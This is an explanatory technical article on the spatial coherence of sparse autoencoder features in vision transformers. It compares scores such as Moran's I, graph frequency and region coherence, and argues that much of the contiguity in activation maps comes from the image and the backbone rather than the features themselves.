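# Spatial coherence of sparse autoencoder features in image models

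## From an image to a feature's activation map

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope each direction will match something a person could name. The method came to image models from language models. In an image model, each direction (an SAE feature) has one value for every small square of the picture, so researchers can display its values as a heat map. Some heat maps highlight one connected region, such as a dog's nose or a lawn, while others show scattered specks. Spatial coherence is the general name for scores that measure this difference.

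Researchers use these maps to interpret features, and tidy maps are easier to interpret. How good a guide tidiness is to a feature's meaning depends on how the map is produced, which starts with the image model.

### Patches and attention

Most of the image models discussed here are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches when P is 14, and a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches when P is 16. Both patch sizes are common, and their numbers are easy to mix up.

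The model flattens the pixels of each patch into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix, producing one vector per patch, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size. It then adds a position embedding to each vector. This is a learned vector that is specific to the patch's position in the grid and the same for every image. At the start of training, these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, patches that are close together have similar embeddings, and the pattern of similarities shows the grid's rows and columns. The model also includes a vector called the class token, which has no place in the grid and whose final state represents the whole image.

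The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base size), each with two parts. One part, a small ordinary network, transforms every patch's vector separately. The other is self-attention, and it is the only place where patches exchange information. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

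A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys of all patches, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The patch's new vector is its old vector plus the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The formula does not favour neighbouring patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which attention gathers information. They found that in the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) already cover most of the image while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth.

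So a late-layer vector still has a position in the grid, but its content comes partly from elsewhere in the image. An extreme case occurs in DINOv2, a widely used backbone (the pretrained model whose activations the SAE is trained on) that learned from images alone. A small share of its patch vectors are unusually long. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) samples the longest 2.37% of patch vectors at layer 8 and reports that they tend to sit in background regions with little information. These vectors probably don't encode much about the background patches at their positions.

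### The sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE, researchers freeze the backbone, run a large set of images through it and collect the patch vectors from one layer. The standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline for language models, has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The input x is one patch vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds learned offsets, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The output z, called the code, has one entry per feature, which is that feature's activation value at the patch. The decoder approximates x from the code. Each column of its matrix D is the decoder direction of one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the activation values.

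There are many more features than dimensions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use 24,576 features for vectors of length 768. With that much room an autoencoder could copy its input in countless uninformative ways, so the training loss charges for activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the activation values, weighted by λ. Neither term includes concepts, objects or human labels. If features match concepts, it is because concepts happen to be an efficient way to reconstruct the vectors.

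As a side effect, the penalty on activation values pushes all of them towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. A later variant, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n vectors, so one patch may have many active features and another few. After training, a fixed threshold determines which entries to keep.

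The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the mean number of active features per patch. TopK activates exactly k features in each patch, BatchTopK activates k on average, and with the penalty the number depends on training. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained penalty-based SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to captions, and found 300 to 700 active features per patch. Comparable SAEs on the language model GPT-2 average 20 to 50 per token. In every layer of CLIP, the count was higher at the centre of the image than at the edges.

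### One patch at a time

The encoder's equation uses the vector from a single patch and does not include the patch's row or column number. Researchers usually flatten the grid of vectors into a list and treat each entry as independent, as *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes for video frames. Stevens and colleagues trained on a random sample of 100 million patch vectors, so their training did not use the grid.

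In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition. When an image's 256 vectors are shuffled, the SAE returns the same 256 codes in the new order, and the loss does not change. The training objective therefore does not reward a feature for covering a whole region or penalize it for leaving holes.

The backbone adds a position embedding at the start, so a patch vector may carry its grid position even though the SAE does not receive that position as an input. Mencattini and colleagues averaged DINOv2's vectors at each grid position over many images, which removes most of the image content, and a projection of the averages still resembled the grid. An SAE feature could therefore in principle respond to a position, such as the upper left, as readily as to content, such as grass.

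### The map and the name

For a given feature and image, the activation map shows the feature's activation value at each of the 256 patches, arranged on the 16 by 16 grid. Most maps are blank. If k is 32 and the dictionary has 24,576 features, one image yields 256 × 32 = 8,192 non-zero values, an average of one for every three features. To see what a feature does, researchers therefore have to search for images where it is active.

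The sparsity rule can also affect whether the map has holes, even with the same backbone and image. Under TopK, a feature is active at a patch only if it ranks among the k largest there. It can drop out in the middle of a lawn because a shadow or a stray leaf in that patch activates other features more strongly, even though its own response hardly changes. Under the penalty, or with BatchTopK's fixed threshold, whether a feature is active at a patch depends only on its own value.

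Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues run the SAE over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gather the patches and images where a feature's value is highest, and write down what they have in common. They also start from a single image and look for its features. A user marks some patches, such as those on the wing of a blue jay, and the program adds up the codes of those patches, takes the strongest features, and shows other images that activate them. For the blue jay's wing, the other images suggested "blue feathers". Stevens and colleagues treat such a name as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing the feature and observing how the model's prediction changes.

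Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, rely more directly on the map. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features and works on CLIP's 14 by 14 grid. For each feature, they keep the images with the highest image-level activation as references. They then use the map as a soft segmentation mask, multiplying each patch of the picture by the feature's activation there, so that inactive parts go dark and active parts stay visible. The visible parts may be yellow flowers or a dog's coat. One feature picked out the hen in two pictures of different styles.

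These examples are successes that someone chose to show. Lim and colleagues also report a large cluster of features that are rarely and weakly active, and they could not interpret many of those whose activity spreads over many different classes.

A name can also fit the examples that suggested it and still be wrong. Stevens and colleagues had found a CLIP feature for Brazilian imagery (the flag, the Rio skyline, the pavement pattern at Copacabana) and looked for a counterpart in DINOv2. One feature responded to their Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps, so they dropped the Brazilian label. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, with a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" was much too broad, but it scored well on an automated test because the score depended mostly on covering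 the cases where the feature was active and little on avoiding false alarms.

### From a tidy region to a meaning

Spatial coherence scores encourage people to infer that if a feature's map covers one tidy region, and that region contains a dog's nose, then the feature stands for dogs' noses. People seldom write this inference out, but it is built into the practice. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that the common naming methods all presuppose features that are localised in space and coherent in meaning. Mencattini and colleagues make the reverse inference, calling features with fragmented maps harder to interpret and trust.

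Inferring what activated a feature from where it is active can be unreliable. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature they label "Despair", which is active when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. In their example, its highest value falls on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the attention layers to the input and found that the pills were driving it. From the heat map alone, one would have guessed that the feature had something to do with floors. They then checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those that peaked away from the evidence behind them. Such features were scarce before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22 of the 24-layer model. Han and colleagues concede that these are judgements by eye, and they cover only one backbone. Still, 14% is too many to ignore, though most of the features they checked did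 peak where one would expect.

Even the right region contains more than one property. A patch of plumage has a colour, a texture and a pattern, all in the same squares. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two features with nearly identical top images and regions. One tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is, but no measurement of the region's shape could distinguish them.

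It helps to define the inference's premise and conclusion so that neither definition includes the other. An activation map is contiguous if the feature's active patches touch one another. A program can check this from the map's 256 values without the image, once someone has decided which values count as active and whether patches that meet only at a corner count as touching. The scores differ on these choices.

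A feature is semantically meaningful if it responds to one nameable concept across images, and does so because of that concept. This is a property of the feature, not of any single map. The lamps ruled out a consistent response across images for "Brazil". The causal condition distinguishes responding to a pattern's presence from responding to its density, and establishing it takes evidence from outside the map, such as annotated images or interventions on the feature.

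The definitions allow any combination of the two properties. A feature that was active along the left edge of every photograph would have contiguous maps but represent no concept. Conversely, Han and colleagues flagged a late-layer feature that they read as "three", and there is no reason to expect the evidence for "three" to form a single contiguous region. How often the two properties occur together in trained SAEs is an empirical question.

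The word "coherence" makes all this harder to keep straight, because in the SAE literature it already names something else. Dictionary coherence is the largest cosine similarity between two decoder directions. Mencattini and colleagues write it for directions of length one as

μ(D) = max |dᵢ · dⱼ|, over all pairs i ≠ j,

and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) lists nearly the same quantity, without the absolute value, simply as "Coherence". It depends on the decoder alone: no image enters into it, and no grid. The preferred direction is also the opposite one. High dictionary coherence means that at least two features point almost the same way, so researchers usually want it low, whereas those who score activation maps usually want spatial coherence high. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,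 add that low dictionary coherence often serves as a stand-in for interpretability, although near-perpendicular directions do not guarantee that any of them matches a human concept.

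## How spatial coherence scores work

Spatial coherence has no agreed formula. Some scores come from geography and signal processing, others from work on SAEs, and two scores can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders. Most are calculated from one activation map and a rule about which patches are neighbours. The simplest rule is that neighbours share a side, which gives 480 neighbouring pairs on a 16 by 16 grid. Another 450 pairs touch only at a corner. The calculations below use the 480 side-sharing pairs, except where noted.

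Suppose a feature has the value 1 at 12 patches and 0 at the other 244. The table gives four scores for six arrangements of those 12 patches, all away from the edge of the grid. A domino here is two patches side by side.

| Arrangement of the 12 patches | Adjacent pairs | Share in largest component | Moran's I | Graph frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 3 by 4 block | 17 | 12/12 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
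| Outline of a 4 by 4 square | 12 | 12/12 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Three separate 2 by 2 squares | 12 | 4/12 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Straight line | 11 | 12/12 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Six separate dominoes | 6 | 2/12 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Twelve isolated patches | 0 | 1/12 | −0.06 | 0.53 |

High values mean a more contiguous map in the first three score columns. In the last column, low values do.

### Adjacent pairs and connected components

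The most direct score counts the neighbouring pairs in which both patches are active. With aᵢ = 1 for an active patch and 0 for an inactive one,

A = Σ aᵢaⱼ, over all neighbouring pairs.

In the solid block, each of the 3 rows has 3 horizontal pairs and each of the 4 columns has 2 vertical pairs, so A = 9 + 8 = 17, the maximum for 12 patches. In general, n active patches can form at most 2n − 2√n pairs, rounded down, so the raw count grows with the size of the region. Dividing A by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1 that is easier to compare across maps.

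The score counts only adjacent pairs, so it doesn't measure whether the whole map is connected. Three separate 2×2 squares have 12 adjacent pairs, while an unbroken line of the same total size has 11, so the map in three pieces scores higher.

To measure whether the pieces join up, one can sort the active patches into connected components. Two patches belong to the same component if a path of neighbouring active patches links them. The score is the share of active patches in the largest component:

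L = (patches in the largest component) / n

L runs from 1/n, when no two of the n active patches touch, to 1, when they all form one piece. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) describe the SAE fault they want to fix as "fragmented coverage (i.e., disjoint regions)", and L is the score closest to that description.

L does not detect holes, although a hole in the middle of an object is one of the two kinds of fragmentation. The outline of a square scores a perfect 12/12 even though its four middle patches are inactive. L can also change sharply when a single patch changes. Two separate 2 by 3 blocks score 6/12, and adding one patch that connects them raises the score to 13/13. A feature that perfectly covers two dogs standing apart in one photograph would score about half. A feature that is active at only one patch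 always scores 1, so its score is uninformative.

Some tables of SAE results have a "connectivity" column, which is unrelated to connected regions. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* uses the term for how many different combinations of concepts occur together. Chiaburu and colleagues also include a "Connectivity" column, next to their column for dictionary coherence.

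### Moran's I

Both of these scores need a cut-off between active and inactive patches. Moran's I uses the activation values themselves. It is the correlation between a patch's value and its neighbours' values:

I = (N/M) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zⱼ − z̄) / Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the feature's value at patch i and z̄ is its mean over the map. N is the number of patches (256) and M is the number of neighbouring pairs (480). The upper sum runs over the neighbouring pairs and the lower sum over the patches.

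For the solid block, the mean is 12/256, or about 0.047, so an active patch is 0.953 above the mean and an inactive patch is 0.047 below it. The 17 pairs of active neighbours contribute 0.908 each, a total of 15.44. The 14 pairs that cross the block's border contribute −0.045 each, a total of −0.63. The other 449 pairs, in which both patches are inactive, contribute a total of 0.99. The upper sum is therefore 15.80 and the lower sum is 11.44. Multiplying their ratio by 256/480 gives 0.74.

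On Moran's I, a checkerboard of equal and opposite values scores −1, a map with one half active and the other half inactive scores 0.93, and random layouts score near zero. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026) turns gene measurements into pictures and compares their Moran's I values with those of null layouts rather than with a fixed threshold.

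*Focus Is All You Need* (Gallego, Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2019) distinguishes image scores such as Moran's I, which depends on how pixel values are arranged, from those such as variance, which depends only on which values occur and so stays the same when the pixels are moved around. The paper looks for the lowest Moran's I, the opposite of what people who study SAEs look for, because it aims for sharp edges in images from a camera that records changes in brightness. A high Moran's I means only that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and whether that is desirable depends on the purpose.

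In the table, the outline of a square and the three separate squares have the same Moran's I because they have the same number of active patches and the same number of adjacent active pairs. These two counts determine Moran's I for any map that contains only zeros and ones and has no active patch on the edge of the grid. For such maps, Moran's I only puts the pair count on a convenient scale.

Moran's I does add information when the values vary, though not always information one would want. If one of the solid block's two inner patches is ten times as strong as the other eleven, Moran's I falls from 0.74 to 0.24, close to the value for six scattered dominoes, even though the same patches are active and still form one piece. This happens because the strong patch dominates both sums and differs sharply from its neighbours. A feature with a strong peak inside a broad region can therefore score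 as fragmented on Moran's I but whole on the component share.

### Graph frequency

Mencattini and colleagues score each feature by how quickly its values change across the grid. They begin with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbours:

E = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², over all neighbouring pairs.

For a map of zeros and ones, E is the number of patch sides on the border between active and inactive patches: 14 for the solid block, 48 for twelve isolated patches. Stronger activations would raise E even if the shape stayed the same, so they divide it by the map's total energy around its mean, and then by a constant:

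f = E / (λ × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²)

The constant λ is the largest value that the ratio can take on the grid, about 7.92 for side-sharing neighbours, so dividing by it keeps f between 0 and 1. It is also the largest eigenvalue of the grid's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which patches are neighbours. For the solid block, f = 14 / (7.92 × 11.44) = 0.15. The name comes from an analogy with sound. Any map on the grid is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from those that change gradually across the image to those that alternate from patch to patch. f is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their energy.

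For a single map, graph frequency f is Geary's contiguity ratio multiplied by a constant. Geary's ratio, which Gallego and colleagues also list, is an older statistic from geography that compares squared differences between neighbours with the overall variance. Graph frequency therefore shares the weaknesses of Moran's I: it cannot distinguish the outline from the three squares, and a single strong peak raises it.

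Making the same comparison at longer distances shows how large a feature's regions are. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) do this in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs trained on vectors that describe 10-metre pixels of satellite imagery. For each distance, they take all pairs of pixels that far apart, halve the mean squared difference in the feature's activation, and divide by the feature's variance. The result usually starts low for close neighbours and rises towards 1 for distant pixels. They define the correlation length as the smallest distance at which the result reaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. For the 3 by 4 block, with the variance taken from the same map, the result is 0.33 at a distance of one patch and 0.70 at two, so the correlation length is two patches.

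Benson and colleagues consider the scale at which a feature varies to be part of what it represents, since roads and single trees vary over a few metres and climate zones over hundreds of kilometres. They therefore do not treat a short correlation length as a defect. The same reasoning surely applies to photographs, where a good feature for eyes should have smaller regions than a good feature for sky. Neither Moran's I nor graph frequency adjusts for this difference.

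### Scores of the whole code

Each score so far describes a single feature's map, so it misses the second kind of fragmentation, in which several features divide up one region. If one feature covers the left half of a lawn and another covers the right half, both maps are perfectly contiguous. The split appears only when we compare the complete codes (the values of all features at each patch) of patches on the two sides.

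A simple score is the sum of all features' Dirichlet energies. Mencattini and colleagues use a similar sum as a penalty when training their SAEs. The sum rises along the seam in the middle of the lawn, but also where the lawn meets a dog and the code should change. Distinguishing a seam from a real boundary requires a human-labeled map of the regions.

Region coherence, also from Mencattini and colleagues, uses such records. They take photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel carries a label such as "sky" or "wall", and compute the score as follows:

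1. Fit the annotated regions to the 16 by 16 patch grid, and discard unlabelled patches and patches on region boundaries.
2. Within each image, subtract each feature's mean over the remaining patches, so that features active everywhere do not make all patches look alike.
3. For every pair of patches, compute the cosine similarity of their codes, which is 1 when the codes point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Leave out patches whose code is entirely zero.
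4. Sort the pairs by their distance on the grid. At each distance δ, average the similarity of pairs within one region, s_within(δ), and of pairs in different regions, s_between(δ), first in each image and then over images.
5. Average the difference over all distances at which both kinds of pair occur:

Region coherence = 100 × mean over δ of [s_within(δ) − s_between(δ)]

In principle the score runs from −200 to 200. A standard TopK autoencoder with 16 active features per patch scored 15.5.

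Sorting pairs by distance is important because two patches in the same region are usually close together, and close patches tend to have similar codes whatever they show. For example, suppose the similarity between codes is 0.6 at a distance of one patch and 0.2 at a distance of eight, regardless of region. If most within-region pairs are one patch apart and most cross-region pairs are eight apart, a plain comparison of averages would show a difference close to 0.4. Comparing pairs at matched distances would correctly show no difference.

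Region coherence depends on how finely the annotators divided the image. If a dog is one region, a code that distinguishes its nose from its coat lowers the within-region similarity, although many people would count that distinction as a strength. Discarding boundary patches probably removes thin objects altogether, since a lamp post one patch wide has no interior. The final average gives every distance equal weight, even distances that few pairs span.

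Region coherence has another limit that matters more for the link between contiguity and meaning. It compares patches only within the same image, and it uses the outlines of the regions but not their names. A code that marked out each region correctly but used different features for grass in every photograph would therefore score as well as one with a stable grass feature. The score measures how well the code follows annotated regions, not how a feature responds to one concept across images.

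Mencattini and colleagues have a second label-based score for the whole code, which compares its smoothness with that of the annotated regions. They split both the codes and the region masks into the slow and fast wave patterns described above. Leaving out the constant pattern, they compute the share of total energy at each frequency, then take the base-2 logarithm of the code's share divided by the masks' share. A result of 0 means the shares are equal at that frequency, and a result of 1 means the code's share is twice as large. This is more informative than rewarding the smoothest possible code, because the masks provide a target. However, the target has the same flaw as region coherence. Masks of whole objects contain little fine detail, so a feature that correctly follows eyes or window frames adds to the apparent excess at high frequencies.

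Labels can also be used to score single features. The F1 score that Mencattini and colleagues use measures the overlap between a feature's active patches and the mask of a class such as "grass", penalizing both missed patches and false alarms. It gives evidence about what a feature responds to but doesn't measure contiguity. If a feature covers 50 of the 100 patches in a mask, F1 is the same whether those 50 form one solid half or a checkerboard.

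All of these scores, whether or not they use labels, assume that a feature activates at the same position as the part of the input that caused it. When this is false, a map can have an excellent score but mark the wrong region. Han and colleagues tested the assumption using a method that traces activations back to the parts of the input that caused them. They started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one, recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. In one condition they inserted the patches where the feature had been most active, and in the other they inserted the patches that the tracing method marked as important. The traced patches restored the activation much better across the layers, with a modest gain even for features that behave locally.

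This may be a more serious problem in some layers than in others. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports a related test on the transformer's own features. The test blacks out the inactive patches of an image, then a growing percentage of the active ones, and counts how many patches remain active. In every layer except the last, the count falls in proportion to the number removed, as it should if each activation depends mainly on its own patch. Mencattini and colleagues take their vectors from the last layer of DINOv2, so the positions in their maps may be less reliable than those from earlier layers, although the result may not carry over to other models.

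### The ViSAEBench metric

*ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, presents seven metrics for comparing vision SAEs, including a "novel spatial coherence metric specific to vision". The formula for this metric was not available as of October 2026. The abstract, published on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, does not define the metric or the chance level behind one of the main findings, that SAEs trained on one of five backbones show no spatial structure beyond chance.

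Assigning the metric to any of the families above would therefore be a guess. The abstract doesn't specify whether the metric applies a threshold, which patches count as neighbours, or how it handles images in which a feature is inactive. Gohil and colleagues say they are releasing their evaluation library and all 60 of their SAEs, and the code would answer these questions. Until then, their finding supports a comparison between backbones under one fixed procedure, but their values can't be converted into Moran's I or any other score.

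*D-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs for image generators, reports a similarly named score, "feature coherence", which is the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of patches that serve as evidence for a feature. It measures how similarly an image encoder represents those patches, regardless of where they are in their images, so it is not a spatial score.

### What changes the score while the feature stays the same

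Computing a spatial coherence score involves several choices unrelated to the feature, and some of them change the score as much as a real difference between features would.

Scores that count active patches depend on the activation threshold. Mencattini and colleagues count any value above zero as active when they compute F1. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* counts a patch as active only above 0.5, but activation scales differ between models, so the same threshold can be strict for one and loose for another. If a map has the solid block at strength 1 and 20 isolated specks at strength 0.1, a threshold of zero gives 32 active patches, and the largest component holds 12/32 of them. A threshold of 0.5 removes the specks and raises the share to 12/12. Moran's I on the raw values hardly changes, from 0.74 without the specks to 0.72 with them. A higher threshold can also break up a region.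 If a 3 by 5 region has a middle column at strength 0.3 and the rest at strength 1, a threshold of zero gives one piece of 15 patches, and a threshold of 0.5 gives two pieces of 6.

**Scores depend on the definition of a neighbour.** Twelve patches in a diagonal line, as a leash or a handrail might produce, touch only at their corners. If neighbours must share a side, the line has no adjacent pairs and a largest component of 1/12. If corners count too, it has 11 pairs and a largest component of 12/12. For the solid block, counting corners raises the number of pairs from 17 to 29 but lowers Moran's I from 0.74 to 0.64. Mencattini and colleagues use a wider definition, in which two patches are neighbours if they are at most two horizontal or vertical steps apart, so an interior patch has 12 neighbours. Under that definition, the solid block's graph frequency is roughly 0.35, compared with 0.15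 in the table.

A solid shape has a lower Moran's I when it covers fewer patches, because a small shape has more border for its area. A lamp seen from across the street may fill a 2 by 2 block of patches, and the same lamp seen close up may fill an 8 by 8 block. A feature that covers the lamp exactly in both photographs has a Moran's I of 0.52 in the first and 0.87 in the second. Averaging Moran's I over features therefore favours features for large things, such as sky and walls, over features for small things, such as eyes and buttons, even if every feature covers its object exactly. Comparing features only with others that have a similar number of active patches removes most of this effect.

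A finer patch grid affects the scores in the same way as a closer photograph. If a model with 14-pixel patches receives a photograph at 448 pixels instead of 224, the grid grows from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32, and a region of 3 by 4 patches becomes 6 by 8. If the feature still covers the same part of the picture, Moran's I rises from 0.74 to 0.87, and graph frequency falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Scores from backbones with different patch sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

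A feature has one map per image, so its score depends on which images are used and how they are weighted. The graph frequency of Mencattini and colleagues divides the Dirichlet energy summed over all images by the summed total energy, so images with strong activations count for more. Suppose a feature covers a solid block at strength 10 in one image and twelve isolated patches at strength 1 in each of nine others. Its combined graph frequency is 0.19, which suggests a smooth feature, but the plain average of the ten separate values is 0.49. The combined value shows where the feature's energy goes and the average shows what a typical map looks like, so both are legitimate summaries.

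The choice of images also affects the score, though less obviously. Mencattini and colleagues show an automated rater the seven images with the highest activation summed over patches, and Lim and colleagues similarly rank reference images by activation over the whole image. A sum is large when the feature covers many patches, so these rules favour images with large active regions, which have higher values of Moran's I. A score from these images will probably be better than one from a random sample of the images where the feature is active.

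When a feature is inactive across a whole image, its map is blank and has no variance, so Moran's I becomes zero divided by zero. If a feature is active in 50 of 1,000 images and its score averages 0.74 on those 50, counting the other 950 as zeros lowers the average to 0.037, which reflects how rare the feature is more than how contiguous it is. Leaving blank maps out is better for measuring shape. Graph frequency does this automatically, since a blank map adds nothing to either sum. Mencattini and colleagues compute it only for features that are active somewhere.

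Excluding features with too little evidence can also mislead, because an SAE could have an excellent average based on only the few features that were active often enough to measure. *D-Scope* therefore reports both the mean coherence of the features with enough evidence and the coverage, which reflects how many of the sampled features had enough. If no feature qualifies, coherence is undefined and coverage is zero. Contiguity scores would also be more informative if reported with coverage, the threshold, the neighbour rule and the typical number of active patches.

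## The case that contiguity comes from the image and the backbone

An SAE encodes each patch vector separately, so any contiguity in a map must already be present in the backbone's vectors. The SAE can only preserve, sharpen or lose it.

A high spatial coherence score may mostly reflect the SAE's input, which gets its spatial pattern from both the image and the backbone. Photographs are smooth, since a patch of sky usually borders more sky, and the backbone adds position embeddings and mixes information between patches. If this sceptical view is right, even a meaningless feature should have fairly contiguous maps.

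### Why arbitrary directions produce connected regions

A short calculation supports the claim about meaningless features. Before the sparsity rule takes effect, a feature's value at patch i is w · xᵢ plus a constant, where xᵢ is the patch vector and w is the feature's row in the encoder matrix. Subtract the mean vector from every xᵢ and ignore the constant, which doesn't affect the shape of the map. Then define two matrices:

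C₀ = average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all patches

C₁ = average of xᵢxⱼᵀ over all neighbouring pairs, counting each pair in both orders

The variance of the map is wᵀC₀w, and the covariance between neighbours is wᵀC₁w. If both are averaged over a single image, dividing the covariance by the variance gives the map's Moran's I.

Now let w be a random vector of length one, with every direction equally likely. For any matrix C, the quantity wᵀCw is a sum of terms Cₐᵦwₐwᵦ. When a and b differ, the term averages to zero, because wₐ is positive as often as it is negative. When they are the same, wₐ² averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. So wᵀCw averages tr(C)/d, where tr(C), the trace, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The d cancels, which leaves

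average neighbour covariance / average variance = tr(C₁)/tr(C₀)

Here tr(C₁) is the mean dot product of neighbouring patch vectors, and tr(C₀) is the mean squared length of a patch vector. Their ratio is the autocorrelation of the activations, and calculating it doesn't require training an SAE. If neighbouring vectors are similar, random directions tend to give smooth maps.

A threshold turns a smooth map into blobs. Suppose, for illustration, that the values at neighbouring patches are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and that a patch counts as active when its value is above the median. If a patch is active, the probability that a given neighbour is also active is 1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π, or about 0.70, compared with 0.50 if the values were independent.

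SAE features are much sparser than this, which makes the contrast larger. If only the top 5% of values count as active, the neighbour of an active patch is active with probability 0.31, about six times the chance level of 0.05. On a 16 by 16 grid, the 13 or so active patches would form about 7 adjacent pairs on average, compared with about 1 if their positions were independent. A person would see clumps in such a map, even though the calculation doesn't involve any concept.

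The formula divides one average by another, so individual directions can be much smoother or rougher than it suggests. The directions in a trained encoder are also not random. Directions with high variance dominate both traces, which matters a lot in some backbones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance of patch vectors in the Base size of DINOv2. Suppose the neighbour correlation is 0.1 along that direction and 0.7 along every direction orthogonal to it. The ratio is then only 0.12. Registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the unusually long patch vectors, reduce the dominant direction's share to about 4%. With the same two correlations, the ratio would rise to 0.68. Anyone who uses tr(C₁)/tr(C₀) as a baseline should therefore first check whether a few directions account for most of the variance.

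In Benson and colleagues' work on satellite imagery, SAE features were less contiguous than the input vectors they came from. They averaged activations over areas of the imagery and computed Moran's I between neighbouring areas. For AlphaEarth, one of their two sets of input vectors, the median was 0.65 for the raw dimensions and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the different SAEs, including one with a random, frozen decoder. For the other set, Tessera, the median was 0.47 for the raw dimensions and 0.22 for a BatchTopK SAE.

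Sparsity alone lowers Moran's I, so this drop isn't necessarily a fault in the SAEs. In the illustration above, the correlation between neighbours is 0.6 for the original values and falls to 0.41 after the median threshold and to 0.27 when only the top 5% are active. The satellite scores use averages over areas, so these figures aren't directly comparable with them, but the effect is in the same direction.

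### Contiguous patterns from white noise

The calculation doesn't separate the image's contribution from the backbone's. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) isolated the backbone's contribution by giving several backbones white noise instead of images. Each pixel of white noise is independent of its neighbours, so any spatial pattern in the resulting vectors must come from the backbone.

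For each backbone, they collected the keys of all patches in the last layer and found the directions along which these keys vary most. They laid out the values along each direction on the patch grid and computed Moran's I. A direction counted as coherent if its score was at least three standard units above the value expected without spatial structure. On DINOv2's 32 by 32 grid, this means a Moran's I above roughly 0.09, which is a low threshold. They tested the directions in order of decreasing variance and stopped at the first one that failed. This gave 62 coherent directions out of 768 in DINOv2 Base and 13 in its successor, DINOv3 Base. The patterns were aligned with the grid in DINOv2 and resembled smooth waves in DINOv3. DINO, the predecessor of both, showed only a weak gradient from top to bottom.

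The 62 directions in DINOv2 account for 53% of the variance of the keys on natural images, and the 13 in DINOv3 account for 65%. By the same trace argument as above, a random direction in DINOv2's keys gets on average over half of its variance from directions that form patterns on pure noise.

The same directions can also respond to what is in a photograph, so this does not mean that half of the contiguity is an artefact. Lin and colleagues also did not train SAEs, and their main results are for keys, whereas SAEs usually use a layer's output vectors. Still, their test shows that a contiguous map can arise when the image contains nothing to represent. Running an SAE on white noise would show which of its features behave like this, and would take little compute.

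### The ViSAEBench comparison

If contiguity comes mostly from the input, changing the backbone should change the scores more than changing the SAE does. Gohil and colleagues provide the most direct test of this in *ViSAEBench*. They trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five Base-size vision transformers, which represent four general approaches to pretraining. They scored the SAEs on the seven metrics, which cover four dimensions of interpretability.

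Gohil and colleagues split the variance of each metric into a part due to the backbone and a part due to the SAE's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the sparsity level). The backbone explains over 90% of the variance on three of the seven metrics and over 60% on five. The hyperparameters dominate only for reconstruction error. They conclude that evaluations on a single backbone often measure the backbone more than the SAE.

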